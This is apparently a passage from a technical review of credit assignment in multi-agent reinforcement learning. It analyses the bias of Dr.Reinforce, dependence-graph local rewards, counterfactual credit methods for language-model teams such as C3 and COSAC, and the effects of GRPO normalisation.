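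They also prove that the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged and conclude that Dr.Reinforce converges to a local optimum. The proof has a gap because it treats the whole subtracted sum as fixed while averaging over the agent's move at time t. The term at time t is fixed, but the later terms contain the states sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂ and so on, which the move influences. The argument works for tasks with one step, and for longer tasks only if the agent's moves don't influence later states.

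The damage is easy to work out exactly. At any later step, the agent draws its move from the same probabilities that weight the subtracted term. Given the state and the others' moves at that step, the average reward therefore equals what the agent subtracts, and the difference averages zero whatever state the team has reached. On average, only the term for the current step remains:

average update for the move at t = E[R(sₜ, xₜ) · ∇ log πᵢ], discounted by γᵗ.

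Dr.Reinforce thus trains an agent to raise the team's next reward and ignore all later ones. The later terms add only noise. In the earlier two-step example, the first move raises the reward only at the second step, so the agent would never learn to make it.

Dr.ReinforceR has the same problem, and oddly, it gets worse as the network becomes more accurate, because the network then removes more of the delayed effects from the average update. A network that always predicts zero subtracts nothing, which leaves plain REINFORCE with no bias.

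The good results are compatible with this flaw. In the landmark task, the reward depends on how far each landmark is from its nearest agent, so a step in the right direction is rewarded immediately. The predators' task was harder, since approaching from a distance brings no immediate reward. But their networks received the prey's relative position as input, and may have generalized from what they learned one step out of range to longer distances. In a task where an agent must give up reward now for more later, Dr.Reinforce should fail. The repair described earlier, subtracting only the current step's term, would restore the guarantee even with an inaccurate reward network.

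### Leaving out rewards an agent cannot have affected

Le and Ta use this kind of timing argument in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, from January 2026. They consider teams whose score is the sum of one local reward per agent. Each agent's next state depends on only a few other agents, and a graph records which agents can affect which at each step. If agent j's move takes at least three steps to reach agent i through the graph, agent i's rewards in the first three steps cannot depend on that move. Agent j leaves those rewards out of its return and keeps the later ones.

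The omitted rewards act as a baseline that agent j's move doesn't influence, so the estimate is unbiased if the graph is right. Le and Ta prove this and also bound the number of samples needed for learning. Their bound is smaller than the ordinary gradient's by a factor equal to the number of agents if no agent affects any other, but it is no smaller if every agent affects all the others at once.

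How much noise this removes depends on how the designer divides the score among the agents. In the four-agent team, suppose agent 1's local reward is 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ and the others receive 10 points each for playing 1. Agent 1 then drops the other three rewards and learns from its WLU clamped to 0, and its gradient estimate has a variance of 0.80 over the 25-round block. If the designer instead assigns the shared bonus 4x₁x₂ to agent 2, agent 1 has to keep agent 2's whole reward, including the randomness from agent 2's coin, and the variance is 11.05, though the estimate is unbiased in both cases.

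Le and Ta also propose learning the graph when it is unknown. A missing link removes rewards that the agent affected, which biases the gradient much as an incomplete effect set did, while an extra link only leaves some noise in the estimate.

### Language models that read one another's work

Language models in a team usually take turns. One model writes a plan, another writes the answer, and a checker grades only the answer. Each action is an entire message, so an agent has too many alternatives to list. COMA's baseline would hold the later messages fixed, but those messages depend on the agent's own, so the baseline would violate the independence condition.

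Rerunning the team without one agent avoids this. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that answers. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers from the question alone. Since the Solver writes its solo answer without seeing the Thinker's current text, the raw credit gives an unbiased gradient. The same method can't be used for the Solver, because removing it would leave no agent to answer. The Solver instead learns from a blend of the team and solo results, which is not guaranteed to give an unbiased gradient.

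Li and colleagues say that the subtraction reduces variance only if the solo reward is a better guess at the optimal baseline than zero is. A simple case shows that it often isn't. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and the Solver succeeds equally often with and without help. If it succeeds 60% of the time, subtracting one sampled solo result lowers the average squared signal from 0.60 to 0.48. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the same subtraction raises the average from 0.30 to 0.42, because the solo result adds its own randomness. Subtracting the average of many solo results would lower these figures to about 0.24 and 0.21.

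The measured gains are correspondingly small. On 500 mathematics problems, counterfactual credit beat the shared reward for all four base models trained with one optimiser, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. Other results were mixed. One model dropped from 57.5% to 45% on competition problems, and another lost 2.6 points on the 500 problems under a different optimiser. The counterfactual runs also used more grading than the shared-reward runs.

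Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, keep the agent and replace its message. Their method, C3, works as follows.

1. Record everything the agents read during a run.
2. Return to the point just before one agent wrote its message, and sample several alternative messages from that agent.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task after each alternative, one or more times, and average the rewards.
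4. Credit each alternative with its average minus the average for the other alternatives.

Later agents react to whichever message they receive, so C3 counts their reactions as part of the message's effect. C3 excludes each alternative message from its own baseline. The resulting advantage is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks. If the agents changed a database and nobody restored it, the advantage would no longer be guaranteed to be unbiased.

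Li and colleagues assign credit by removing an agent, which Chen and colleagues describe as biased. This is consistent with the result above because the bias is in the credit. Removing the agent shifts the credit of all its possible messages by the same amount, so the credit is a biased estimate of what a message was worth compared with the agent's usual message. A baseline may include any shift that is the same for every message, so the gradient is still unbiased.

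The same work by Chen and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on learned critics. They ranked alternative messages in a two-agent team by running each one 16 times, then compared methods that use less computation against that ranking. C3 with four runs per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the 16-run ranking, close to the 0.73 from a second set of 16 runs. A critic trained on C3's own data reached 0.29, and it did not match C3 even with four times as much data.

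In training, they gave each method eight rollouts per problem on the same two-agent team.

| Source of the advantage | Correct on 500 mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Learned central critic | 69.3% |
| Shared score, compared within a group of runs | 74.5% |
| C3 | 82.8% |

These are averages over five training runs with answers limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved the starting model by 2.26 points across four benchmarks, compared with 1.17 for the critic. That comparison used only one trained model per method, so the large lead in the table may not hold for longer answers.

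C3 then uses its advantages in PPO's clipped objective. The first step on each batch follows the unbiased gradient. Later steps are not exactly unbiased, because they reuse the batch after the policy has changed and because clipping ignores further change in messages whose probability has already shifted past a limit.

Unbiased credit can also be too weak to measure reliably. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages alike. For the first agent in a chain of two, the correlation between the halves was 0.64. In a chain of ten it was 0.01, mostly because the first message hardly affected the final reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists C3 as the only method it covers that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. The limitation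 it gives is that C3 needs more computation as the number of messages and the length of the run increase.

### Fitting the reward instead of rerunning the team

In *COSAC*, Deshmukh and colleagues want counterfactual credit without the extra grading. They start from a sequential version of the AU, which subtracts the team's expected reward given only the messages written before the agent's turn. In the copying example, agent 1 moves first, so it subtracts a constant, 0.2 · 26 + 0.8 · 10 = 13.2. Its utility averages 12.8 after move 1 and −3.2 after move 0, and the difference is the correct 16. This utility is unbiased, but it still varies with the coins of agents 3 and 4, and agent 1 could have removed that variation without adding bias.

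The practical algorithm instead uses a batch of runs to fit a formula for the reward in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount. It then samples how the later agents would respond to alternative actions, and uses the formula to score both the actual action and the alternatives. The agent's signal no longer includes the measured reward, so errors in the formula can bias it. Deshmukh and colleagues prove a bound on this bias, which disappears if the formula is exact.

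They also built a game where the simple formula is badly wrong. Two agents choose in turn among four actions and earn 1 point if their choices are both odd or both even, and lose 1 otherwise. Neither agent's action is good or bad by itself, so a sum of separate contributions can't represent the reward. Measured by regret, the reward lost relative to the best play, the additive version scored 0.144, worse than the 0.104 of the plain shared reward, because its bias did more harm than the noise it removed. Adding a term for each pair of actions, which lets the model represent this reward, lowered regret to 0.084.

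In randomly generated games with milder interactions, the trade was usually worthwhile. With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better than COSAC, with a regret of 0.116 against 0.125. With ten agents, COSAC did better, at 0.102 against 0.125. C3 had the highest regret of the three, 0.273, although its credit is unbiased, because every counterfactual used up part of a fixed allowance of reward evaluations and left fewer for updates. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, C3 allocated the same eight rollouts differently and generated less text by reusing the beginning of each run. The two sets of results differ mainly in the resources a counterfactual requires, and a designer whose grading is expensive has reason to look at the figures in *COSAC* first.

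Its language-model results are less firm. On ten programming tasks, a four-stage team trained with COSAC had 61% less regret during training than one trained on the shared reward. One task accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward. Without that task, the reduction in regret was 24%. Across all ten tasks, COSAC did better on four, worse on four and tied on two. The two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of the 30 paired runs.

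### What rescaling does to unbiased credit

Many of these systems feed their credit into GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The baseline proof doesn't quite cover either operation.

The group's mean includes the answer being scored. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the resulting bias is of order 1/n for a group of n answers. This bias is harmless because a reward minus the mean of the whole group equals (1 − 1/n) times the difference between the reward and the mean of the others. The average gradient therefore keeps its direction and shrinks by a fraction 1/n, which is 12.5% for a group of eight.

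Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it biases the gradient, as *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, notes. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.5 for a question the team answers correctly half the time and 0.22 for one it answers correctly 5% of the time. After the division, the same increase in the chance of success counts 2.3 times as much on the harder question, so the team no longer maximises its average score over all the questions. Dividing everything in a large batch by the same number doesn't have this effect, because it only changes the step size.

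Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the role of the subtracted term. Suppose an agent's messages matter equally on two questions, but the subtraction removes most of the noise on the first and little on the second. The first question then has the smaller standard deviation, so the division gives it more weight in training. Li and colleagues normalise their counterfactual credit before using it, so their choice of what to subtract can affect what the agents learn as well as how noisy the learning is.
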